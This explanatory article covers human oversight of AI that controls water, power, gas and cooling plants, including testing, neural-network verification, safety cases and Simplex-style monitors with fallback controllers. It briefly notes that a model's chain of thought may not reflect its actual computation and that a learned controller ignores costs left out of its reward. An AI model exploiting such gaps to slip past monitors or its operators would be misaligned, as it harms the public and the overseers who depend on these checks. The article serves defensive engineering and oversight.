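# Human oversight of AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and the limits of their diagnostics

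## How AI is used to run infrastructure, and what there is to check

Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure means checking, and where necessary overruling, software that controls power grids, water works, gas plants and cooling systems or advises the people who run them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists power-grid control and water treatment among safety-critical systems, those whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Engineers have long surrounded the automation in such places with alarms, limits and emergency stops. Software that learned its behaviour from data is harder to fit into that arrangement, because no engineer wrote the rule it follows and so none can check it by reading it. They have to judge the software by other evidence, and how much exists depends on the kind of AI and its place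 in the plant.

### A tank, a sensor and a pump

In this example, which uses invented figures of a realistic size, a drinking-water tank on a hill above a town is 5 metres deep and has a floor area of 500 square metres. A pump at the water works fills the tank while the town draws from it. A sensor reads the depth, which is called the measurement. The water company wants the depth to stay near a target, called the setpoint, of 4.0 metres. Every second, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends the pump a command. The command is to deliver 100 litres per second when the water is at the setpoint, and 20 litres per second more for every 10 centimetres the water is below it.

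If the town draws 150 litres per second on a hot day, the tank at first loses 50 litres per second and its level falls. As the level falls, the commanded flow rises, until at 3.75 metres the pump delivers as much as the town draws and the level holds. This is a closed control loop, because the commands take effect without a person approving each one. The part that turns measurements into commands is the controller. Engineers call the hardware and software that measure and move physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the office network.

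Supervisory control sits above the loop. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from every tank, pump and valve in the district and shows them to the operator. The operator is the person in the control room who watches the plant and can change or stop what the controller does. For example, the operator might raise the setpoint before a hot afternoon or take the pump off automatic control. On a single large site, such as a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) does much the same job.

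The safety system is separate from all this. In the tank, it could be a simple float switch at 4.8 metres that cuts the pump's power. The switch shares no sensor or computer with the controller, so a fault in the controller cannot disable it. It only prevents overflow, and does nothing if the tank is running dry. Safety engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. According to the National Academies, a higher level usually means more redundancy, harder testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

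### Where AI enters the loop

A forecasting model predicts a quantity that somebody needs for planning, but it doesn't operate any equipment. For the tank, it would use the weather, the day of the week and past consumption to estimate how much water the town will draw over the next day.

An optimiser proposes settings. Given a goal, such as the lowest electricity bill, it searches for the settings that best meet that goal without breaking a list of limits. It might propose filling the tank to 4.5 metres overnight, when power is cheap, and letting it fall to 3 metres by evening. Most optimisers contain a forecasting model, because they have to predict the effect of each candidate setting.

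Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. During training, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn a larger total over time. The result is a function from observed states to control actions, which the National Academies call a policy or control law. It can be written as action = π(state), where π is the function training has picked to collect the most reward. For the tank, the state could be the level, the hour and the electricity price, the action a pump speed, and the reward the negative of the power bill with a heavy penalty whenever the level leaves the range from 2 to 4.5 metres. A learned controller only evaluates this function in service because the searching was done in training, whereas an optimiser searches again at every step. The controller does not learn to account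 for anything the engineers left out of the reward, such as the wear on a pump that starts and stops forty times a day.

A language-model agent combines a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text, with software that acts on that text, for example by querying a database, opening a log or sending an instruction. If a low-level alarm went off at the tank, an agent could read the alarm history, last night's maintenance notes and the pump manual, and then either write a recommendation for the operator or start the standby pump itself.

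Engineers commonly describe a plant's layout with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels. Sensors, pumps and valves are level 0, and local controllers such as the PLC are level 1. Supervision of one process, including SCADA, the DCS and the operator's screens, is level 2. Site-wide supervision is level 3, and business networks are levels 4 and 5. In joint guidance, CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Together with the deployments described in the next part, that gives a rough map:

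| Kind of AI | Usual level | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | 2 and 3, with small versions on level 1 controllers | Advises |
| Optimiser | 2 and 3 | Advises or acts after approval, sometimes closed loop |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | 2, sending setpoints or commands down to level 1 | Closed loop within fixed limits |
| Language-model agent | 4 and 5 | Advises, but acts if its tools can issue commands |

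AI systems of the same kind can have different amounts of authority. A system that nominally only forecasts can control pumping without anyone's approval if its forecasts feed directly into an automatic schedule. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a range of authority for a single task, rescheduling delayed trains. At one end, an assistant suggests new schedules and checks the ones that dispatchers propose. At the other, a system detects the problem, decides what to do and does it, while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. Railway operators are exploring both approaches.

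### Systems in service, trials and announcements

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre staff vetted and carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, two years later, the system was controlling the cooling of several data centres directly. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of actions would use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any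 time.

The system moved from advice to direct control because operators found that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to Gamble and Gao. The operators had asked whether they could get the savings without that work. Direct control produced average energy savings of around 30 percent, although engineers had deliberately narrowed the system's operating range for safety, which gave up some energy savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gave a figure of around 40 percent for the earlier, advisory version.

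Reviewers disagree about whether this system used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) presents it as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. From the published description, it seems to have been an optimiser running in closed loop, in which neural networks made predictions and a search then chose actions.

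In the follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported live experiments at two sites with the building-management company Trane. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at a university's chiller plant and 13 percent in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Trial and error on a live building would have been expensive and unsafe, so the team trained the agent offline. The agent picked setpoints for the existing controllers to track, and when none of its available actions was safe, it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating sequence. The average savings in these two experiments do not show how the agent would behave in a rare fault.

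The longest record of AI control in heavy industry comes from a Japanese chemical plant. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials and the automation company Yokogawa announced that the plant had formally adopted a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP (Yokogawa, 2023). In a field test, the algorithm had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. The process never stops, and shifts in temperature, heat or feed composition can affect product quality and energy costs, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

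The same algorithm has since been used in a more hazardous process. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas removal strips carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas, typically with a liquid amine solution. The engineers trained and tested the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them one section at a time, and connected them to the existing DCS so that its safety and interlock functions stayed in force. An interlock automatically blocks a dangerous combination of states, such as a pump running against a closed valve. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary cuts of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use. The evaluation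 was still under way when Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* appeared. Engineer Live also repeats a claim that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training. An overseer should want this claim tested, because a simulator can only present the disturbances that somebody thought to include.

Less public information is available about AI in water systems. RL Core, a Canadian company, applies reinforcement learning to water treatment. Before an agent goes live, the company's engineers and the plant's operators set hard limits on chemical concentrations, pump speeds and equipment stress, and the agent then adjusts the process within those limits. Amii, the Alberta research institute with which the company's founders are affiliated, published *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), in which an RL Core engineer cites efficiency gains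 of 10 to 20 percent in some projects. He names no plant, so the figure remains an unverified company claim. In 2026 the company announced a product, RLTune, which Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes as a continual learning layer that works alongside a plant's existing controls. A controller that keeps learning in service may come to behave differently from the version tested before it went live. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announces a planned Water Research Foundation project to test learned control of wastewater disinfection at full scale.

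Grid operators are more cautious. Mussi and colleagues found that grid engineers have little access to automated assistants, and that they work out remedies by hand and verify them in a simulator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electric load, described two forecasting tools it was using. One forecasts the charge held in the system's batteries, and the other forecasts large flexible loads, meaning big consumers that can vary their demand. Both tools are only advisory. They update hourly and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the results of seven conventional models, and a neural network adds a further forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT listed LLMs that would interpret the grid's state and recommend emergency actions, such as cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest, only as a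 potential use.

In the United States, the newest work comes from the national laboratories and so far consists mostly of awards and partnerships. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will develop and evaluate decision support for grid operators with Amazon Web Services, according to a 2026 announcement carried by AZoM. The tests will take place in the laboratory's own operating centre and use scenarios such as wildfire shutoffs and hurricanes. *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* (ExecutiveGov, September 2026) reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a grid foundation model, a large general-purpose model meant to run a billion simulations a day of new demand joining the grid. Brookhaven's related GridSearch screens thousands of possible connection points for data centres and other large loads. In R&D World's *As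 U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for the field claims speedups of up to a thousandfold. Errors in a planning tool like GridSearch can lead to a poorly sited data centre, but the tool does not operate breakers.

### Inside a neural network and a language model

Many of these systems rest on neural networks, so it helps to know what one computes. A network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through layers. Each layer consists of simple units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One unit in a controller for the tank might compute

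a = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1),

where x₁ is the distance below the setpoint in metres and x₂ is the forecast demand as a fraction of the maximum. With the water 0.8 metres low and demand at 0.6, the unit yields 0.9. With the water only 0.25 metres low it yields 0, because the sum is negative. Those results are activations. They go on to the next layer as its inputs, and the last layer's results are the network's output, here a pump speed.

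Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations are recomputed for every input. In this toy unit, it is easy to see that a large activation means roughly "low tank and high demand". In a real network with thousands or millions of units, nobody assigned the meanings, and a single activation may reflect several unrelated things at once.

A language model is a neural network whose inputs and outputs represent text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers process these lists, and the final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token. When the model is part of an agent, the surrounding software checks the output for instructions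 in an agreed format, such as one to start pump 2, and carries them out.

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. This lets the model build on intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. The model computes thousands of activations in each of many layers to produce a token, and the token records very little of them. The mechanism does not guarantee that the written reasons match the computation that produced the command, even though they appear to explain the decision.

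### The evidence an engineer has

The plant's own measurements are the first thing to check, because they show what happened to the water or gas regardless of what the AI computed. But they exist only where someone has installed a sensor, and they show an effect only after it has begun.

A timestamped log of every input reading and output command lets an engineer reconstruct what the AI did and on what data. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping one. Inputs deserve at least as much attention as outputs. Most of the odd prices ERCOT examined in its real-time market came from wrong data fed into the dispatch software, and under its rule-based checks some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. A log doesn't show why a given input led to a given command, or what command a different input would have produced.

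Activations sit between the two. They record the computation itself, and researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect particular properties in them. To collect activations, an engineer needs access to the running model, which a vendor that serves the model over the internet may not give. Some systems have no activations to collect, including most of ERCOT's forecasting models, which are decision trees or related models that follow chains of yes-or-no questions and contain no neural network.

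Self-reports are a model's outputs about its own state, reasons or processing. A language model's self-reports are in fluent prose and include its chain of thought. Learned controllers produce no text, but some give a number instead. Google's cooling agent, for example, calculated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with a low score. Self-reports are the easiest evidence for a busy operator to use, but they come from the system being examined.

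These sources are less independent than they look. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 4.0 metres while the town draws 150 litres per second. The controller commands 100 litres per second, as it should at that reading, and the real level drops by 36 centimetres an hour. The log shows a normal reading and a correct response to it. A neural network's activations would reflect a full tank, and a language model asked about the level would answer, consistently with its inputs, that it is at its setpoint. The float switch never trips, because the water is going down. After a little over eight hours, one metre is left. Flow meters on the pump's outlet and on the main to the town would expose the fault within minutes by showing 100 litres per second going in and 150 coming out while the reported level stays constant.

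## Testing and proof before the system is connected

Engineers could catch the stuck level sensor in the tank example before the controller ran the pump, but only if they deliberately stuck the sensor in a test. Testing before connection moves through stages that increasingly resemble the real plant. The early stages cost little and can cover thousands of situations, while the later, more realistic stages cover only a few, mostly ordinary ones.

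### From written requirements to limited authority

In the traditional process for safety-critical systems, which the National Academies call the V-model, engineers write down what the system must do, design it, and then test the parts and the whole system against those requirements. For the tank, one requirement could be that the level stays between 2 and 4.5 metres as long as the town draws less than 250 litres per second and the level sensor is accurate to within 5 centimetres. Writing this down makes engineers consider what should happen at 260 litres per second, or when the sensor is wrong, and errors cost far less to fix at this point than later. But if nobody has thought of a hazard, there will be no requirement for it, so it won't be tested for later.

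Learned controllers make testing and proof harder because engineers train them with data or a reward instead of coding each requirement. One response is to tie the test data to the list of hazards, as in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For each hazard, engineers check that the test data contain a wide enough variety of the situations that cause it, and that the results stay stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

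In simulation, the controller runs a mathematical model of the plant. A simulator can run years of operation overnight, and engineers can inject combinations of faults that nobody would risk on a live plant, such as a stuck sensor during a power cut on the hottest day of the year. They also know the true state of the simulated tank at every moment, which is never quite possible with a real one. But the test can't find problems that the model leaves out. TR 5469 therefore calls for validating the simulator itself by comparing its results with real measurements. Scoring the runs can also be difficult, because there may be no reliable list of right answers for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers can compare it with a second, well-tested controller, but two systems trained on the same data may miss the same hazards.

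Next, engineers wire the real control hardware to a simulated plant, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. This exposes faults of timing and wiring. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the tank's pump every two minutes and each time tries to correct 120 percent of the deviation it reads. If readings arrive instantly, as they might in a simple simulation, a deviation of 1 centimetre becomes −0.2 centimetres, then 0.04, and dies out. If the real radio link delivers each reading one step late, the deviation e follows

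e(next) = e(now) − 1.2 × e(one step ago).

After the same disturbance, the water level now swings to 1.4 centimetres on the other side of the setpoint, then 1.9 back, then 2.6, and the swings keep growing until the pump reaches its limits. The controller is the same in both tests. Because the water is still simulated, this test also misses a silted pipe that the model leaves out. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to move an AI system onto production equipment only after sufficient testing away from it.

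The learned controller can then run in shadow mode, where it receives the plant's real measurements and computes commands while the existing PLC keeps driving the pump. Engineers learn how it copes with missing readings and badly calibrated sensors, and where it disagrees with the operators, but they do not see what its commands would do to the plant. If the learned controller would have pumped 180 litres per second from noon and the PLC pumped 120, then by one o'clock the tank stands 43 centimetres lower than it would have under the learned controller. From then on, the learned controller is responding to a tank level it would not have produced. Shadow mode would also miss the growing swings caused by the slow radio link, because the excessive corrections never reach the water.

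Only a trial with limited authority shows how the controller's commands affect the real plant. Google narrowed the operating range of its cooling controller, and the engineers at Fadhili introduced their agents one section at a time. The water company might let the learned controller move the flow by up to 20 litres per second above or below the PLC's command, with an operator present and a fallback controller ready to take over. This stage can run for months without a burst main or a failed pump. It also doesn't show what the controller would do outside the narrow band, so a good record with a limit of 20 litres per second is weak evidence of what would happen with a limit of 100.

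### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

A year without a dangerous failure, roughly the length of ENEOS Materials' field test, would therefore support a claim of less than one such failure every 2,900 hours, or about four months.

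Safety engineers want much lower rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, attaches a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level. For functions that work continuously, the ranges and the clean running needed to show that a system is below the top of each range are:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
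|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so demonstrating level 1 would then take 54 years.

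For conventional safety systems, engineers combine known failure rates of hardware parts with redundancy and strict rules for how people specify, write and review the software, rather than testing for 3,400 years. These rules fit learned software badly because nobody wrote it line by line.

Operating hours accumulate faster across many sites or in simulation. Thirty-four identical pumping stations accumulate 34 years of operation in one year. A thousand computers, each simulating the tank at a thousand times real speed, accumulate 3,400 years in a little over a day. But pumping stations in one district share the same weather and software, so their hours are not independent trials, and simulated hours give only the failure rate in the simulator. Changing the controller also resets the count to zero, so a controller that keeps learning in service never accumulates a record for any one version.

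All these figures apply only if test conditions match operation. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) warns that the performance of learned systems can degrade rapidly outside their experimental conditions, and that we should expect small departures from those conditions in physical plants because of signal noise, manufacturing tolerances and recalibrated sensors. If a new factory doubles the town's demand, the 3/T bound from the old demand no longer applies, however large T was.

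### Proving a limit on a network's output

Formal verification covers every input in a region at once. The engineer supplies a neural network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. The software tries to prove that the requirement holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. It often runs out of time before doing either.

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It controls the tank's pump from the same inputs as the single unit shown earlier: metres below the setpoint (x₁) and forecast demand as a fraction of the maximum (x₂). It has two hidden units and one output, y, the pump flow in litres per second:

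h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 50 + 100h₁ − 50h₂

The pipe can carry 220 litres per second. The engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 220 when the water is between 0.5 and 1 metre low, whatever the forecast. The proof must therefore cover every x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and every x₂ from 0 to 1.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. The sum inside h₁ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The sum inside h₂ lies between −0.5 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is largest when h₁ is at its highest and h₂ at its lowest, which gives 50 + 200 − 0 = 250. That exceeds 220, so the proof fails, even though the network has not broken the requirement. The method has combined h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, and no single input produces both.

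Splitting the region helps. When x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 1.5, and the same calculation gives y no higher than 200. When x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, neither sum can be negative, so the max operations do nothing and the formulas combine into

y = 150x₁ + 50x₂,

which is at most 200. Together, the two halves prove that y never exceeds 200 anywhere in the region, with 20 litres per second to spare. Testing a million random inputs would have suggested the same thing without ruling out an exception.

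Practical tools use the same two ideas, splitting the problem and tracking how quantities depend on one another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and their fellow organisers, compares 13 such tools. One standard benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 networks each have 300 units in six layers, take five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and score five possible turn advisories. A typical requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Ten such requirements, four of them applied to all 45 networks, make 186 separate problems. When researchers first tackled these problems, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

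The power-system problems are closer to infrastructure. Grid operators need to find generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while obeying physics and equipment limits, a calculation called AC optimal power flow. A neural network can predict the answer much faster than a conventional solver can compute it, but the prediction may break a limit. The competition's nine networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 weights and constants. The tools try to prove that, for all loads near a known workable case, the prediction violates the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages by no more than a set tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the variations in load do not exactly follow physical laws. The designers also set the tolerances partly by checking how easily a search could find a violation. These problems are a good test of a tool, but a grid company would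 have to choose its own tolerances and loads before a proof meant much for its grid.

Network size severely limits what these tools can prove. The competition's networks range from artificial test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, but a network's inclusion means only that tools may attempt it. Some of the problems for the largest network involve changes to just one pixel. An experiment with image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier is a better guide. One classifier labelled 85 percent of pictures correctly, but the winning tool could prove for only 60 percent that the label was correct and would stay the same after a tiny change in brightness. The tool ran out of time on 14 percent, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each picture.

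A proof also shows only that the network meets its specification, which may omit something important. A network that always switches the pump off would satisfy the 220-litre requirement but leave the town without water. Nor does the proof cover whether the network's inputs are accurate. If the level sensor sticks at a reading inside the proved region, the theorem remains true while the tank empties.

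To prove something about the water, the engineer must add a model of the plant. For the tank, this is an equation saying that the level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by floor area. The software can then check whether the level could ever leave its safe range. If the real tank also leaks 20 litres per second, the proof does not apply to it, because the equation leaves out the leak. To keep a competition problem about a drone's controller manageable, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof of stability covers only that approximation. Another set of problems combines the plant's behaviour and the control rule in a single network. These require a proof of safety across the whole range of states, but their plants have only two to six state variables, while a regional water system has thousands.

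The verification software can itself be wrong. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its results, so a proof with no margin may fail in practice. The margin of 20 litres per second in the tank example would easily cover the rounding error. Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers, and it awards 10 points for a right result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. An AI coding assistant largely wrote vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months.

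### Why language-model agents resist proof

Language models are also neural networks, but almost no part of the method works for them. They use an architecture called the transformer, which is hard to verify. The designers of one set of problems in the competition therefore built two small image-classifying transformers, each with about 70,000 parameters, fewer layers, and a replacement for one standard component. Commercial large language models have billions of parameters.

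Even with a much faster verifier, the engineer would have trouble stating what to prove. "Between 0.5 and 1 metre low" defines a region of inputs, but there is no comparable way to define the set of maintenance notes an agent might read. The output condition is also hard to state, because whether advice is safe depends on what the words mean and on the state of the plant, whereas a limit on pump flow is a number. And because an agent runs its network once for every token and calls tools between runs, a proof would have to cover a long chain of computations and everything the tools might return.

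The competition includes one language problem, which gives an idea of what is feasible. Its designers used a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers. They generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The tools try to prove that a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label. A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

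Engineers can still test the agent, but the statistical limit applies. If an agent correctly handles 300 randomly drawn versions of a low-level alarm, its failure rate on alarms drawn in the same way is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That might be good enough for an assistant whose advice an operator checks, but it is far too weak for a safety function. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software between the agent and the pump. If that software is designed to reject every command above 220 litres per second, engineers can verify that it does so without understanding the model.

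### Safety standards and safety arguments

Functional-safety standards developed around equipment that engineers specify in advance, and some of them explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. TR 5469 classifies possible uses of AI partly by how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing standards suffice for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, such as extra testing and verification. For Class III, no known combination of methods reduces risk enough. Deep neural networks will probably fall into Class II or III.

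The other classification is based on how close the AI comes to the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Level D requires enough separation that the AI cannot affect the safety function. For Class III technology, the technical report identifies no adequate set of requirements at levels A to C. It also allows the AI to keep learning in service only at level D.

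If a learned controller saves electricity by filling the tank close to the brim every night, it makes the float switch act more often. That puts it in level C rather than level D, even if it shares no parts with the switch, so it would have to stop learning before it went into service.

TR 5469 offers guidance but no requirements that a supplier could certify against. BSI, the British standards body, published the case for a successor: existing functional-safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements that engineers are to use alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The series was still in development in 2026. Voting on the committee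 draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April, and a committee draft can change before publication.

Whichever standard applies, somebody has to combine the test results, proofs and assumptions into a judgement about the whole plant. Many industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the tank, the top claim might be that it overflows less than once a century. Two claims would be enough to support this: the learned controller lets the water reach the float switch at most once a year, and the switch fails at most once in 100 times. By the same statistics as before, supporting the first claim takes three years of operation without the water reaching the switch. Supporting the second takes 300 successful trials, which a technician could finish in a few days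 using a bucket.

The argument also depends on a third claim, that the two failures are independent, which no number of bucket trials can establish. An engineer has to look for shared causes, such as a power surge that damages both the controller and the switch. The first claim could also stop being true, because it is based on three years of past demand. If new housing brings the water up to the switch ten times a year, the expected rate of overflow rises to once a decade, even though the switch still passes every test.

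## Monitors of behaviour and fallback controllers

Tests done before a learned controller is connected cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, so engineers also monitor the controller while it runs and keep a simpler one ready to replace it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set safety and performance thresholds at which a plant goes back to non-AI control. A threshold helps only if the simpler controller still has time to keep the plant safe when it takes over, so engineers have to work out how early the switch must happen.

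### The Simplex architecture

An established design for this, the Simplex architecture, puts three components around the plant: the learned controller, a fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that determines which of the two drives the equipment. Each control period has three steps:

1. The learned controller reads the measurements and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the plant by the end of the period.
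3. If the plant might become unsafe on the way, or might end up where the fallback could no longer keep it safe, the monitor gives control to the fallback. Otherwise the command goes through.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the fallback can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, a fast-filling tank with water one centimetre below the brim has not overflowed, but no controller can stop the pump in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable region, which the plant reaches before the safety limit.

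If the plant starts in a recoverable state, it remains in one after each step, so it stays safe whatever the learned controller commands. This Simplex argument depends only on the monitor, the fallback and the model of the plant, so it still holds after the learned controller is retrained, even though retraining resets the record of failure-free hours to zero.

The monitor and the fallback must keep working, however. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects a plant only from faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share a computer and its operating system crashes, the monitor and the fallback may stop too. Running them on separate hardware avoids this, which is also why the float switch shares no parts with the PLC.

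Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, so that engineers can certify a plant whose main controller nobody can verify. Another approach requires no assumptions about the fallback. This makes a system easier to build but gives up the guarantee above, because a state is recoverable only if the fallback can cope with it.

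Control also has to return to the learned controller at some point. If it returns too early, control may keep switching between the two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the monitor to wait until the fallback controller has stabilised the system.

### Where the switch must come

The hilltop tank fills too slowly for a short delay to matter. With the pump delivering 220 litres per second and the town drawing nothing, the level rises only 1.3 centimetres in 30 seconds. A short delay matters more in a small balancing tank at the water works. This tank is also 5 metres deep, but its floor area is only 5 square metres, so a pump delivering 100 litres per second raises the level by 2 centimetres a second when nothing flows out.

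Suppose the monitor needs 10 seconds to read the level, make its prediction and send a stop command, and the pump then needs 20 seconds to stop. If the tank keeps filling at the full rate for all that time, the water rises by

0.02 m/s × (10 s + 20 s) = 0.6 m.

The switch must therefore come at 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 metres. In general,

switching level = limit − fastest rise × (monitor's delay + time to stop).

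A real pump would slow down gradually, which might save 20 of those 60 centimetres, but a safety calculation uses the worst case. Designers of Simplex systems commonly make the same calculation for one control period, multiplying the plant's fastest rate of change by the length of the period and shrinking the recoverable region by the result.

The margin grows in proportion to the delay:

| Total delay | Margin | Switching level |
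|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 50 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 120 seconds | 2.4 m | 2.6 m |

If the setpoint is 4.0 metres, a delay of 50 seconds makes the design useless because the fallback would take over whenever the tank reached its setpoint. A level sensor that can be wrong by 5 centimetres lowers every figure in the last column by another 5 centimetres. The total delay must also be shorter than the process safety time, which is how long a dangerous fault takes to cause harm without intervention.

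Always assuming the worst case wastes capacity. When the water is rising by only half a centimetre a second, 30 seconds adds 15 centimetres, and the monitor could wait until 4.85 metres before intervening. A monitor that accounts for the current rate and the proposed command can let the learned controller operate closer to the limit, but it still has to allow for a sudden change, such as someone closing the outlet valve.

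### A proof for a small power grid

An engineer can work out the recoverable region of a single tank by hand, but doing so for a power system takes more mathematics because many quantities affect one another. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested one method on a simulated microgrid, a small grid with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning regulated the voltage from the solar panels. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage as the power output departs from its setpoint. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts.

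Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. With the fallback in control, h must satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. When h reaches zero, the condition says that it cannot be falling, so the fallback never lets the plant cross into the unsafe region. Every state with a positive h is therefore recoverable. The monitor predicts h one control period ahead under the neural network's proposed command, subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction, and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state is so close to its operating bounds that the error estimate might not hold.

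To test whether the monitor switched too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 492.1 volts, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the 494.4-volt limit.

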